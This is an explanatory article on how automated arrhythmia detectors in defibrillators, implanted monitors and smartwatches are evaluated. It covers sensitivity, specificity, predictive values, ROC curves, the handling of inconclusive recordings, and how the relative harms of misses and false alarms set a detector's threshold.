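# Sensitivity and specificity of automated arrhythmia detectors: why the right balance depends on clinical consequences

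## What does an arrhythmia detector decide, and how are its errors counted?

An arrhythmia is a heartbeat that is too slow, too fast or irregular. An automated arrhythmia detector is software that decides from a recording of the heart whether an arrhythmia is present. It runs in public and implanted defibrillators, implanted recorders, hospital bedside monitors and watches. A detector can fail to flag an arrhythmia that is present (a miss, or false negative) or flag one that is absent (a false alarm, or false positive). Most detectors have an adjustable cut-off, and moving it to reduce misses increases false alarms. How many of each to accept depends on how each error affects the patient, which differs greatly between a defibrillator and a watch.

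### Rhythms and signals

In a healthy heart, an electrical impulse starts in the upper chambers (the atria) and spreads to the lower chambers (the ventricles), making the muscle contract as it passes. In atrial fibrillation (AF), the atria fire chaotically, the ventricles follow at irregular intervals, and the heart fills and pumps less well. AF is the most common type of arrhythmia, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's *Arrhythmias Types*. It is seldom an emergency, but it raises the risk of stroke and often comes and goes without symptoms.

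The dangerous rhythms start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast, regular beating of the ventricles. A few beats often do no harm, but a longer run can turn into ventricular fibrillation (VF), in which the ventricles quiver instead of pumping and the patient can die within minutes. In asystole the ventricles produce no electrical activity, and the recording is nearly flat. The American Heart Association's *Adult Advanced Life Support* (2025), a set of resuscitation guidelines, recommends an electric shock for VF and for ventricular tachycardia without a pulse. Asystole also stops the circulation, but there is no fast rhythm for a shock to end.

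Detectors identify these rhythms from one of two signals. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage through electrodes, usually on the skin. Each normal beat produces a small bump, the P wave, as the atria activate, and then a tall spike as the ventricles do. In AF, the P waves disappear, the baseline wavers, and the gaps between spikes become irregular. Photoplethysmography (PPG), the method most watches use, shines light into the skin and measures how blood volume changes with each pulse. In AF, the pulses vary in spacing and height.

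The review *Wearable devices in atrial fibrillation* explains that a basic PPG device has trouble separating AF from other rhythms that make the pulse uneven, such as extra early beats, because PPG cannot register a P wave. For the same reason, the Asia Pacific Heart Rhythm Society's 2026 guidelines require a confirming ECG after screening with any tool that does not record one. They accept a single-lead ECG for diagnosis if a physician has reviewed it.

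### From signal to yes or no

An arrhythmia detector cuts the recording into short windows and computes a score for each, with higher scores where the arrhythmia looks more likely. Early atrial fibrillation (AF) detectors computed the score from the irregularity of the gaps between beats, while newer ones use a neural network trained on labelled examples. The detector reports the arrhythmia in any window whose score is above a threshold.

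Mishra, Adam and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network*. They trained a network on 67,432 ECGs, 9,628 of them with AF. It takes ten seconds of ECG and returns a number between 0 and 1 that can be read as the probability of AF. They fixed the threshold at 0.5 before testing, which is optimal only if the probabilities are accurate and a miss does as much harm as a false alarm.

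Some detectors have no visible threshold. *Deep Neural Networks for Automatic Atrial Fibrillation Detection Using Long-Term Ambulatory Electrocardiography* (Sedha, Lipponen and colleagues, 2026) describes a network, tested at a Finnish university hospital, that has three outputs for each ten-second window: AF (together with atrial flutter, a related and more organised rhythm), any other rhythm, and unreadable. The window gets the label with the highest output, which amounts to a cut-off even though nobody chose its position. The software then discards any stretch of AF shorter than 30 seconds, because European guidelines treat only longer episodes as clinically relevant, and merges episodes that lie close together. Discarding short stretches removes false alarms but risks extra misses, and merging does the reverse, so these rules shift the balance of errors much as a threshold does.

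### The two-by-two table

A detector's errors are counted against a reference standard, usually an ECG that experts have read. In an invented example, experts find AF in 100 of 1,000 ECG recordings. A detector flags 90 of those 100 and 45 of the 900 recordings without AF.

| | AF present | AF absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 (misses) | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

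Five basic measures come straight out of this table:

- Prevalence = recordings with AF ÷ all recordings = 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10%
- Sensitivity = flagged recordings with AF ÷ all recordings with AF = 90 ÷ 100 = 90%
- Specificity = unflagged recordings without AF ÷ all recordings without AF = 855 ÷ 900 = 95%
- Positive predictive value (PPV) = flagged recordings with AF ÷ all flagged recordings = 90 ÷ 135 = 67%
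- Negative predictive value (NPV) = unflagged recordings without AF ÷ all unflagged recordings = 855 ÷ 865 = 98.8%

Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 1*, complained that sensitivity and specificity have "confusingly similar names". Both are calculated within a column of the table, starting from the patient's true state, which nobody knows when the detector gives its result. The predictive values are calculated within a row, starting from the result that the patient or nurse has. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, call the predictive values more clinically relevant for that reason.

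The two views can look very different. The invented detector wrongly flags only one in twenty of the recordings without AF, and yet one flag in three is wrong, because recordings without AF outnumber the others nine to one. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, give the formulas that connect the columns to the rows:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

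NPV = [specificity × (1 − prevalence)] ÷ [(1 − sensitivity) × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)]

With the invented figures, the first formula gives 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.045), or 67% again. Both formulas include prevalence, so a PPV from one group of patients does not apply to a group in which AF is rarer.

The table also depends on the unit counted. Sedha and colleagues ran their network on 1,039 recordings of 24 to 48 hours each and filled in the table twice. Counting hours, the network found 2,918 of the 3,029 hours of AF or flutter and wrongly flagged about one hour, for a sensitivity of 96.4% and a PPV of 99.96%. Counting recordings, it flagged all 142 that contained AF or flutter and 11 of the 897 that did not, for a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 98.8% and a PPV of 93% (142 of 153). Half a minute of false AF is negligible within a day of ECG, but it is enough to make the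 whole recording a false positive. The hourly figures suit a cardiologist who wants to know when AF began and ended, while the figures per recording suit a clinic that wants an alert when a patient has AF at all.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose the designer of the hypothetical detector lowers its threshold, so that weaker evidence is enough for a flag. Each recording's score stays the same, but the detector now flags 97 of the 100 recordings with AF and 180 of the 900 without.

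| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 10 | 3 |
| False alarms | 45 | 180 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 97% |
| Specificity | 95% | 80% |
| PPV | 67% | 35% |
| NPV | 98.8% | 99.6% |

Each column shows an operating point, which is the sensitivity and specificity at a given threshold. With the change in threshold, the detector finds seven more recordings with AF but gives 135 more false alarms, about 19 for each additional AF recording.

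Real detectors can face a similar trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. In *Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children*, a model that looks for any abnormality in a child's ECG had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 84% at the threshold that maximised the sum of the two. Raising the sensitivity to 95% required lowering the threshold to 0.022, which reduced the share of ECGs classified correctly from 83% to 52%.

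Such a low threshold can make sense because neural networks often give scores close to 0 or 1. In the test collections that Mishra and colleagues used, between 76% and 99% of the scores were below 0.05 or above 0.95. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 therefore had little effect. On 800,034 ECGs from an American hospital, sensitivity fell from 78.0% to 72.3% and specificity rose from 97.4% to 98.1%. A designer who wants a very different balance from such a network has to set the threshold close to 0 or 1.

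### The ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows a detector's performance at every threshold, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) on the horizontal. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a tutorial, describes how to trace it. The threshold starts above every score, so the detector flags nothing, both rates are zero, and the curve begins at the bottom left corner. As the threshold is lowered, the curve moves up whenever the threshold passes the score of a recording with AF, and right whenever it passes the score of a recording without AF. Once the detector flags everything, the curve has reached the top right corner.

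For the invented detector, the curve climbs steeply to 90% sensitivity at a false-alarm rate of 5%, then flattens, reaching 97% sensitivity at a false-alarm rate of 20%. A score unrelated to the rhythm would, on average, produce a straight diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A perfect score would produce a curve through the top left corner, where there are no misses and no false alarms.

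People often summarize the curve by the area under it (AUC, or AUROC), which is 0.5 for the diagonal and 1 for a perfect detector. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen recording with AF has a higher score than a randomly chosen recording without it, so it measures only ranking. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave the area unchanged, even though hardly any patient would then cross the old threshold. They add that no value of the area shows that a model is useful, because the area doesn't reflect the harm of either error.

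The area under the curve and the operating point also do not determine each other. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows formally that the operating point does not determine the area, and the invented detector illustrates this. Its curve must pass through 90% sensitivity at a 5% false-alarm rate. The lowest such curve stays at zero sensitivity up to that false-alarm rate, then jumps to 90% and remains there, giving an area of 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The highest starts at 90% and jumps to 100% immediately after the 5% false-alarm rate, giving an area of 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 = 0.995. The detector's area could be any value between these two.

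Mishra and colleagues found that the network had a high area under the ROC curve on both a Brazilian collection of ECGs (0.960) and MIT-BIH, an old American collection of portable recordings (0.995). But its errors differed greatly between the two at the same threshold of 0.5. It detected only 58% of the AF in the Brazilian ECGs, with a specificity of 99.3%, while in MIT-BIH it detected 99% and wrongly flagged a tenth of the windows without AF.

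*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) argues that no known use of the ROC curve coherently informs clinical decisions, because the choice of treatment depends on the patient's own probability of disease and not on the rates plotted on the curve's axes. Van Calster and colleagues agree that the decision should depend on the probability and the harms, but still list the area under the curve among the essential things to report, since a model that cannot rank patients cannot help with any decision. The criticism seems right for a doctor who has a probability for one patient. It applies less to a device maker, who must often fix one threshold before any patient arrives and needs to know which pairs of sensitivity and specificity are available.

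### Accuracy when the arrhythmia is rare

Accuracy, the share of all recordings that the detector classifies correctly, can mislead when few recordings show AF. The invented detector's accuracy is (90 + 855) ÷ 1,000 = 94.5%. Software that never flagged anything would miss every case but still be 90% accurate, because 900 of the 1,000 recordings are without AF. At the lower threshold, the detector finds 97 of the 100 cases, yet its accuracy is 81.7%, which is below the 90% for software that flags nothing.

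This happens with real detectors too. AF was present in 757 of the 8,477 windows of the MIT-BIH collection, so never flagging would be 91.1% accurate. From the sensitivity and specificity that Mishra and colleagues report, their network's accuracy works out at about 90.6%, although it found 99% of the AF. On the Brazilian ECGs, of which only 2% showed AF, the same calculation gives 98.5% for the network and 98.0% for never flagging, although the network missed four in ten AF cases. Accuracy counts misses and false alarms equally, and when the arrhythmia is rare it depends mostly on the recordings without it.

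The ROC curve avoids this because it shows the two errors separately. Its shape depends on the detector and on the patients whose recordings went into it, and a better sensor or network can raise it. Choosing a point on the curve requires weighing the consequences of each error. The more sensitive of the invented detector's two thresholds finds seven more recordings with AF but raises 135 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to the seven people if their AF goes undetected, and on what doctors, or the device itself, will do to the other 135.

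## When is it fair to compare two detectors' figures?

A detector with a sensitivity of 95% is not necessarily better than one with 90%, because it may have a lower threshold. Its testers may also have counted in a different unit, left out recordings that the software could not read, or tested so few people that chance explains the gap. Any of these can change a figure by more than the difference between rival products.

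### The unit of counting

Testers can score a detector by the beat, fixed-length window, minute, episode or patient. The Finnish network that Sedha and colleagues tested had a PPV of 99.96% when scored by the hour and 93% when scored by the recording. The spread can be even wider for an insertable cardiac monitor, a small recorder under the skin that monitors heart rhythm for years. Birgersdotter-Green, Ojeda and colleagues (2025) tested one made by Abbott in *Atrial fibrillation detection performance of an insertable cardiac monitor*. For up to a week, 135 people with the monitor also wore a Holter, a portable ECG recorder. Experts who could not see the monitor's output found 522 AF episodes of at least two minutes in the Holter recordings, all in 39 patients.

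| Unit | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100% (39 of 39) | 83.3% (80 of 96) | 70.9% |
| Episodes | 99.4% (519 of 522) | none | 79.9% (1,004 of 1,256) |
| Time | 93.0% | 99.3% | 97.4% |

Specificity is much lower when calculated per patient than when calculated by time, for the same reason that the Finnish network's PPV was lower for recordings than for hours. Specificity cannot be calculated per episode because, as *Diagnostic value of implantable loop recorder in patients undergoing cryoballoon ablation* points out, nobody can define a true-negative episode.

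Even in the row for episodes, the sensitivity is a share of the experts' 522 episodes, while the PPV is a share of the monitor's 1,256 detections. Since 1,004 of those detections were correct, the monitor must have split many long episodes into pieces, each counted as a separate correct detection.

Pooling has a similar effect, because patients with many episodes dominate the total. Birgersdotter-Green and colleagues found a pooled PPV of 79.9%, which fell to 69.1% when they averaged the PPVs of individual patients. *"Real-world" performance of the Confirm Rx SharpSense AF detection algorithm*, a British study of an older Abbott monitor, reports a PPV over 16,230 recordings of 75% pooled and 67% averaged by patient.

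The minimum episode length also affects a detector's figures. For the newer Abbott monitor, the PPV rose from 79.9% for detections of at least two minutes to 87.4% for ten minutes, 97.1% for an hour and 100% for a day. Evans, Kamsani and colleagues (2025) looked for the best minimum in a conference study, *Optimal AF Detection Duration for Loop Recorders*. Physicians checked 197 AF alerts from a Medtronic monitor and found that 55 were false. A 15-minute minimum would have suppressed 80% of the false alerts and still detected AF in 88% of the patients who had it, with a median delay to diagnosis of zero days.

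Evans and colleagues measured sensitivity per patient, because one correct alert is enough for a diagnosis, and specificity per alert, because staff have to review every alert. But their figures can't fairly be compared with those for the Abbott monitor, because their sample contained only alerts. Their specificity of 0.80 was therefore calculated from false alerts rather than from patients or hours without AF, and AF that never triggered an alert could not count as a miss.

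Accuracy measured beat by beat can hide errors that a doctor would notice. In *Considerations on Performance Evaluation of Atrial Fibrillation Detectors* (2021), Butkuvienė, Petrėnas and colleagues ran a detector that relies on irregular beat spacing on a recording with eight AF episodes, and it reported 518. Because most of the reported episodes were short, with a median of 15 beats, the detector still labelled 98.1% of the AF beats and 98.0% of the other beats correctly, and its ROC curve looked almost perfect. Butkuvienė and colleagues also found that shorter windows worsened the figures, and that episode counts depended on how much a detected episode had to overlap a real one. They conclude that testers should compare figures only if they were calculated in the same way.

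Hospital monitors often have a per-beat specificity above 99%, and in that range a small difference in specificity can mean hundreds more false detections per patient per day. Wang (2013), in *Proposed New Requirements for Testing and Reporting Performance Results*, calculated the number of false detections for premature ventricular beats, which are early beats that start in the lower chambers. A heart beating 70 times a minute produces about 100,000 beats a day, so a specificity of 99.5% means 500 false detections per patient per day, while 99.8% means 200.

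Wang, who worked for the monitor maker Philips, proposed that manufacturers report the number of false detections directly. PPV figures also need care when compared, because PPV depends on how common the abnormal beats are. In the two standard test collections, between 7% and 9% of all beats are premature ventricular beats, and most monitored patients have far fewer. For a patient with 24 such beats a day, a detector with 95% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity would have a PPV of only 4.4%.

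### Recordings that the detector cannot read

A watch that records an ECG can answer "inconclusive" or "poor recording" as well as yes or no, and the two-by-two table has no row for such answers. Campo, Elie and colleagues (2022), in *Atrial Fibrillation Detection With an Analog Smartwatch*, tested a Withings watch on 262 cardiology patients, with a simultaneous hospital ECG as the reference standard. That ECG was unreadable in four patients. The watch gave these answers for the other 258:

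| Watch's answer | AF | Normal rhythm | Other arrhythmia |
|---|---|---|---|
| AF | 77 | 0 | 11 |
| Normal | 3 | 109 | 9 |
| Other | 7 | 3 | 23 |
| Noise | 13 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 113 | 45 |

Across all the recordings in the first two columns, the watch had a sensitivity of 77.0% (77 of 100) and a specificity of 96.5% (109 of 113). Excluding the rows for "other" and "noise" raised the sensitivity to 96.3% (77 of 80) and the specificity to 100% (109 of 109).

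Both pairs of figures leave out the 45 patients with other arrhythmias, and the watch reported AF in 11 of them. If specificity is the share of all people without AF whom the watch doesn't flag, the table gives 93.0% (147 of 158). So the same data support a specificity of 93%, 96.5% or 100%.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends a conservative rule, "intention to diagnose", which counts an inconclusive result as a miss if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if not. *Smartwatch Electrocardiograms for Automated and Manual Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation* (Abu-Alrub, Strik and colleagues, 2022) applied this rule to three watches, then repeated the analysis without the inconclusive recordings. All three watches recorded the same 200 patients, half of them in AF. The Samsung watch had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 81% under the rule, and 94% for both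 without the inconclusive recordings.

The order of the watches changed too. This table uses the paper's counts because its percentages don't quite match them, and sensitivity and specificity appear to be swapped in places.

| Watch | Sensitivity, inconclusive = miss | Sensitivity, inconclusive left out |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 87% (87 of 100) | 93% (87 of 94) |
| Samsung | 88% (88 of 100) | 95% (88 of 93) |
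| Withings | 78% (78 of 100) | 98% (78 of 80) |

The Withings watch did not classify 20 of the 100 patients in AF but was usually right about the rest, so it ranks last if unclassified patients count as missed cases and first if they are excluded.

Other studies show drops of similar size. Apple's own study reported 98.3% sensitivity and 99.6% specificity. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Single-Lead Electrocardiograms Using the Kardia Mobile App*, including the unclassifiable recordings would lower these to 90.5% and 85.2%. *Detection of Arrhythmias Using Smartwatches* describes an independent test of the Apple Watch on 734 patients, in which sensitivity fell from 88% to 69% and specificity from 98% to 81%.

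Leaving out inconclusive results biases estimates of accuracy, but counting them all as errors can bias them too, according to a review of methods by Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*. The right choice depends largely on why the recording failed. If a finger slipped off the electrode, the user can try again and nothing is lost. But in the Withings study, the watch returned "noise" for 13 of the 100 patients with AF and only one of the 113 with a normal rhythm, so leaving out those recordings removed AF cases that the watch could not classify.

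An "inconclusive" message also has different consequences from a false report of AF, so merging the two loses information. The best practice is to report inconclusive results in their own row, as the radiology paper also advises, so that readers can apply either rule. Few studies make this possible. Stahlmann and colleagues cite a survey in which only a third of diagnostic studies adequately reported how often inconclusive results occurred and how the researchers handled them. The problem extends beyond watches, since tests of shock algorithms may cover only the analyses in which the algorithm reached a decision.

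### How much a small study can show

*Comparative Evaluation of Consumer Wearable Devices for Atrial Fibrillation Detection* (Wouters, Gruwez and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of consumer devices. At a Belgian hospital, 122 cardiology patients used four devices in random order during a simultaneous hospital ECG. The Apple Watch and KardiaMobile 6L, a handheld recorder, each recorded an ECG. The phone apps FibriCheck and Preventicus used PPG through the phone's camera. Patients had up to three attempts with each device.

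| Device | AF detected | False alarms | Specificity | Patients with no readable recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KardiaMobile 6L | 29 of 29 | 3 of 84 | 96.4% | 9 |
| Apple Watch | 27 of 27 | 2 of 91 | 97.8% | 4 |
| FibriCheck | 30 of 30 | 1 of 90 | 98.9% | 2 |
| Preventicus | 29 of 29 | 2 of 89 | 97.8% | 4 |

All four devices had a sensitivity of 100%, and their specificities ranged from 96.4% to 98.9%. The P value was .50, so if the devices were equally specific, differences at least this large would arise by chance about half the time. The best and worst devices differed by only two false alarms. This is no reason to prefer one device, but it doesn't show that they are equal, because a study of this size could easily miss a real difference.

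The perfect sensitivities are also less certain than they look. If the Apple Watch's true sensitivity is *p*, its chance of detecting all 27 AF cases is *p*²⁷. That chance is 25% for a true sensitivity of 95%, so a perfect result would not be surprising. At a true sensitivity of 87.2% it is 2.5%, the usual cut-off for the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. The result is therefore compatible with any true sensitivity from about 87% to 100%, and at 87% the watch would miss about one AF case in eight.

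The confidence interval narrows slowly as the number of cases grows. Campo and colleagues had correct results in all 109 cases of normal rhythm, and the lower confidence limit for specificity was still 96.7%. Raising that limit to 98% would take 183 cases, all classified correctly.

A large number of detections doesn't help if they come from a few people. Birgersdotter-Green and colleagues had 1,256 detections, and the simple 95% interval for the PPV was 77.6% to 82.1%. But detections from one patient tend to be right or wrong together, for instance because that patient has frequent early beats. Adjusting for this lowered the estimate to 70% and widened the interval to 57.2% to 80.3%. Wang recommends using the bootstrap to calculate intervals for all such figures. In this method, software draws many new samples from the test data, with replacement, and measures how much the results vary.

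### The same patients or separate studies

Testing two detectors on the same patients makes a small study more informative. Suppose one detector finds 90 of 100 AF cases and another finds 96 of 100. If the two detectors were tested on different patients, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 1 point in favour of the first detector to 13 points in favour of the second, so chance could explain the gap.

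Now suppose both detectors were tested on the same 100 patients, and the second found every case that the first found plus six more. The detectors disagree on only six patients, and the second is right about all six. If the detectors were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and all six would go the same way only about 3% of the time. A difficult patient is difficult for both detectors, so the comparison largely cancels out the variation between patients. Stahlmann and colleagues prefer this paired design for the same reason.

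Even when two detectors are tested on the same patients, inconclusive recordings can mean that their figures are based on partly different groups. In the study by Wouters and colleagues, FibriCheck gave an answer for all 30 patients with AF and the Apple Watch for only 27. If the other three counted as misses, the watch's sensitivity would fall from 100% to 90%.

Comparing figures from separate studies is much less reliable, because more than the device differs between them. *Electrocardiogram Devices for Home Use* reports that KardiaMobile's sensitivity for AF was 97.5% in one study, but 78.9% on a geriatric ward and 54.5% on a cardiology ward in another. Differences in the mix of patients probably explain part of this variation. A rival with a published sensitivity of 85% would look worse than KardiaMobile if compared with the first study and better if compared with the second.

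Pooling many studies doesn't remove the problem. *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* (Barrera, Solorzano and colleagues, 2025) combined 26 studies and estimated a sensitivity of 94.8%. *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation* (Iqhrammullah, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) combined 18 studies of watches that record an ECG and estimated a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 94% for the watches' automatic classifications.

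The two teams included different studies, and Barrera and colleagues also included PPG watches. Their treatment of inconclusive recordings may matter too. They counted a miss only when a watch classified AF as normal, and they used the higher pair of figures from the Withings study by Campo and colleagues, 96.3% and 100%.

Both teams measured heterogeneity with I², the share of variation between studies that exceeds what chance would produce. Values above 75% usually count as high. For sensitivity, I² was 95% in one analysis and 93% in the other, and for specificity it was 99% and 96%. Nearly all the variation therefore comes from real differences between the studies, such as their patients, devices and rules for unreadable recordings. Barrera and colleagues included studies whose reported share of low-quality recordings ranged from 1% to 87.6%. They also found signs that small studies with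 good results were more likely to be published, which would make the average too high.

A ranking of brands from such data would be close to meaningless. In the analysis by Barrera and colleagues, pooled sensitivity was 93.6% for Apple and 88.6% for Withings. In the other analysis the order reverses, with 84% for Apple and 85% for Withings. The intervals overlap widely in both analyses. Barrera and colleagues also list the ScanWatch, a Withings model, separately from "Withing's", with a sensitivity of 96.3%. Iqhrammullah and colleagues found that sensitivity varied with brand, but it also varied with the study's year, country and design, and 18 studies are too few to separate these influences.

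### Different thresholds

Even when two detectors are tested on the same patients, with the same unit of analysis and the same rule for inconclusive results, their figures may differ only because their designers chose different thresholds. A buyer who saw the hypothetical AF detector's two operating points on separate boxes would think they came from different products.

A tester with access to both detectors' scores can compare them fairly by drawing their ROC curves from the same recordings and comparing the curves over the whole range. Alternatively, the tester can adjust one detector's threshold until both have the same specificity, then compare their sensitivities. That specificity should be close to the one planned for actual use, because detectors that perform equally well at 80% specificity may differ greatly at 99%.

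Consumer watches seldom show their detectors' scores, so an outside tester can measure only one operating point for each. One watch is then clearly better only if it has higher sensitivity or specificity and is at least equal on the other. Under the strict rule used by Abu-Alrub and colleagues, the Apple watch (87% sensitivity, 86% specificity) did better than the Withings watch (78% and 80%) on both. Neither the Apple nor the Samsung watch (88% and 81%) was clearly better, because Samsung had higher sensitivity but lower specificity.

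Birgersdotter-Green and colleagues passed all 1,256 of the monitor's detections through a neural network that sorted them into true and false. The network kept all 1,004 true detections and removed 183 of the 252 false ones. On those recordings, the monitor with the network was better than the monitor alone, regardless of how much misses or false alarms matter.

When one ROC curve lies above another everywhere, the higher one is better for any use. When the curves cross, each detector is better over part of the range. Take two invented detectors, A and B, each with two possible thresholds:

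| | Sensitivity at 99% specificity | Sensitivity at 90% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 80% | 90% |
| Detector B | 70% | 97% |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 recordings show AF. At its strict threshold, detector A misses 20 cases and raises 9 false alarms. At its loose threshold, detector B misses 3 and raises 90. Choosing B over A prevents 17 misses but adds 81 false alarms, or about 4.8 for each miss prevented.

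Whether B is better therefore depends on the ratio of the net harm of one miss to the net harm of one false alarm. B is better if the ratio is above 4.8, and A is better if it is below. The areas under the two curves can't show which detector is better because they don't account for harm. The cutoff also changes with prevalence. If only 10 of the 1,000 recordings showed AF, B would prevent 1.7 misses on average but raise 89 extra false alarms, so it would be better only if a miss did more than 52 times as much net harm as a false alarm.

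## How do the consequences of errors set the threshold?

The ratio of harms used to choose between detectors A and B, called the cost ratio or *r*, also determines where to set a single detector's threshold. If the detector's scores are accurate probabilities, the designer needs only this ratio to set the threshold.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a detector accurately estimates the probability *p* that a recording shows AF. The letters below stand for the harm of each of the four outcomes in the two-by-two table. Even a correct flag involves some harm, because treatment has side effects and some treated patients still have strokes.

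| | AF present | AF absent |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | T (true detection) | F (false alarm) |
| Not flagged | M (miss) | N (correctly unflagged) |

Over many recordings with the same *p*, the average harms are:

- Harm of flagging = p × T + (1 − p) × F
- Harm of not flagging = p × M + (1 − p) × N

When *p* is low, flagging does more harm, and when *p* is high, not flagging does. At the break-even point the two are equal, and rearranging gives:

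p × (M − T) = (1 − p) × (F − N)

Here M − T is the net harm of a miss, or how much worse off a person with AF is if the detector fails to flag it. F − N is the net harm of a false alarm. Dividing the first by the second gives the cost ratio *r*, which at the break-even point equals (1 − p) ÷ p. The threshold is therefore:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + r)

If a miss does four times as much net harm as a false alarm, the threshold is a 20% probability of AF. Flagging 100 recordings that each have this probability prevents 20 misses and causes 80 false alarms on average, and the two harms balance because 20 × 4 = 80. The threshold is 50% if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, 5% if a miss is 19 times as harmful, and 1% if it is 99 times as harmful. If a false alarm is four times as harmful as a miss, the threshold is 80%.

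The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published the medical form of this rule in 1975. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) describes it as simple enough to use at the bedside, though few doctors have adopted it outside teaching.

*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The paper measures harm as the percentage of patients who die or become severely ill, estimated at 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a detected cancer, 5 for an unnecessary operation and 0 for a benign tumour left alone. The net harm of a miss is 95 − 15 = 80, so the ratio of harms is 80 ÷ 5 = 16 and the risk threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 16), or about 6%.

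*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) extended the rule to cover a doctor who can order a test before treating. It sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the higher one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the doctor should test and base the treatment decision on the result. Most AF detectors are used in a similar sequence, since an alert from a watch normally leads to a confirming ECG before any treatment. The harm of a false alarm is then mostly that of an unnecessary test, which is much smaller than that of unnecessary treatment.

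### The same rule on the ROC curve

Many detectors produce scores that are not probabilities. A designer can still find the best threshold from the ROC curve, but must also know the prevalence.

Lowering the threshold slightly raises sensitivity by a small amount and raises the false-alarm rate by another. The number of misses that this prevents is proportional to prevalence × the gain in sensitivity. The number of false alarms that it adds is proportional to (1 − prevalence) × the rise in the false-alarm rate. The change is worthwhile if the misses prevented, multiplied by *r*, outweigh the added false alarms. The gain in sensitivity divided by the rise in the false-alarm rate is the slope of the ROC curve, so the condition is:

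slope > [(1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence] ÷ r

The curve usually flattens from left to right, so the best operating point is where its slope has fallen to the value on the right-hand side of this formula. Metz's *Basic Principles of ROC Analysis* (1978) finds this point by calculating the average cost of a diagnosis, and Rousson and Zumbrunn's *Decision curve analysis revisited* (2011) states the slope rule in terms of the threshold probability.

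Lowering the hypothetical AF detector's threshold raises sensitivity by 7 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 15, an average slope of 0.07 ÷ 0.15 = 0.467. At the hypothetical prevalence of 10%, the lower threshold is better if *r*, the harm of a missed AF recording relative to that of a false alarm, is above 9 ÷ 0.467, or about 19. This matches the 19 false alarms for each additional AF recording detected. At a prevalence of 1%, *r* would have to be above 99 ÷ 0.467, or about 212.

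Prevalence appears in the slope rule but not in the rule for probabilities because an accurate probability already takes it into account. In an appendix on choosing test thresholds, the US National Academies show that the slope at any score equals the likelihood ratio, which is the frequency of that score among people with the disease divided by its frequency among people without it. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the score indicates disease. Multiplying it by the odds of disease before the test gives the odds afterwards.

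Suppose a recording has a score that is 20 times as common in recordings with AF as in recordings without it. In a clinic where 10% of patients have AF, the odds of AF before the recording are 1 to 9, so the odds afterwards are 20 to 9, a probability of 69%. In a population where 1% have AF, the same score gives odds of 20 to 99, or 17%. If *r* is 4, the threshold is 20% in both places, so the detector should flag the recording in the clinic but not in the general population.

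*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses the same calculation to adapt a model to a population with a different prevalence of AF. This works only if AF recordings from the two populations look alike, and recordings without AF do too.

The 1980 version of the threshold approach does not fully account for this dependence on prevalence, because it treats a test's sensitivity and specificity as fixed. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* points out that many tests give a graded result, so the best pair of sensitivity and specificity changes with the probability of disease before the test. A doctor who ignores this will order too few tests, because a test with an adjustable threshold is useful for a wider range of patients than one with a fixed threshold.

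### The cost ratios behind common defaults

Researchers often choose a threshold by a statistical rule that doesn't account for harm. A popular rule is to maximise Youden's index, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. William Youden, who proposed the index in 1950, wrote that it "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives". The claim still appears in papers such as *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease*, a 2026 paper on a test of memory and thinking.

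*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that maximising Youden's index treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad only if half the people tested have the disease. The index gives equal weight to one percentage point of sensitivity and one of specificity, but these can represent very different numbers of people. Among 100,000 people with an AF prevalence of 2%, one point of sensitivity is 20 misses and one point of specificity is 980 false alarms. Maximising the index therefore treats one miss as equal to 49 false alarms.

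Maximising Youden's index generally selects the point where the slope of the ROC curve is 1. By the slope rule, this is the best point only if *r* equals (1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence, which is 3 at a prevalence of 25% and one-third at 75%. Smits objects that judgements of harm shouldn't change with prevalence. An oncologist wouldn't regard a missed lung cancer as less serious in men than in women because lung cancer is more common in men.

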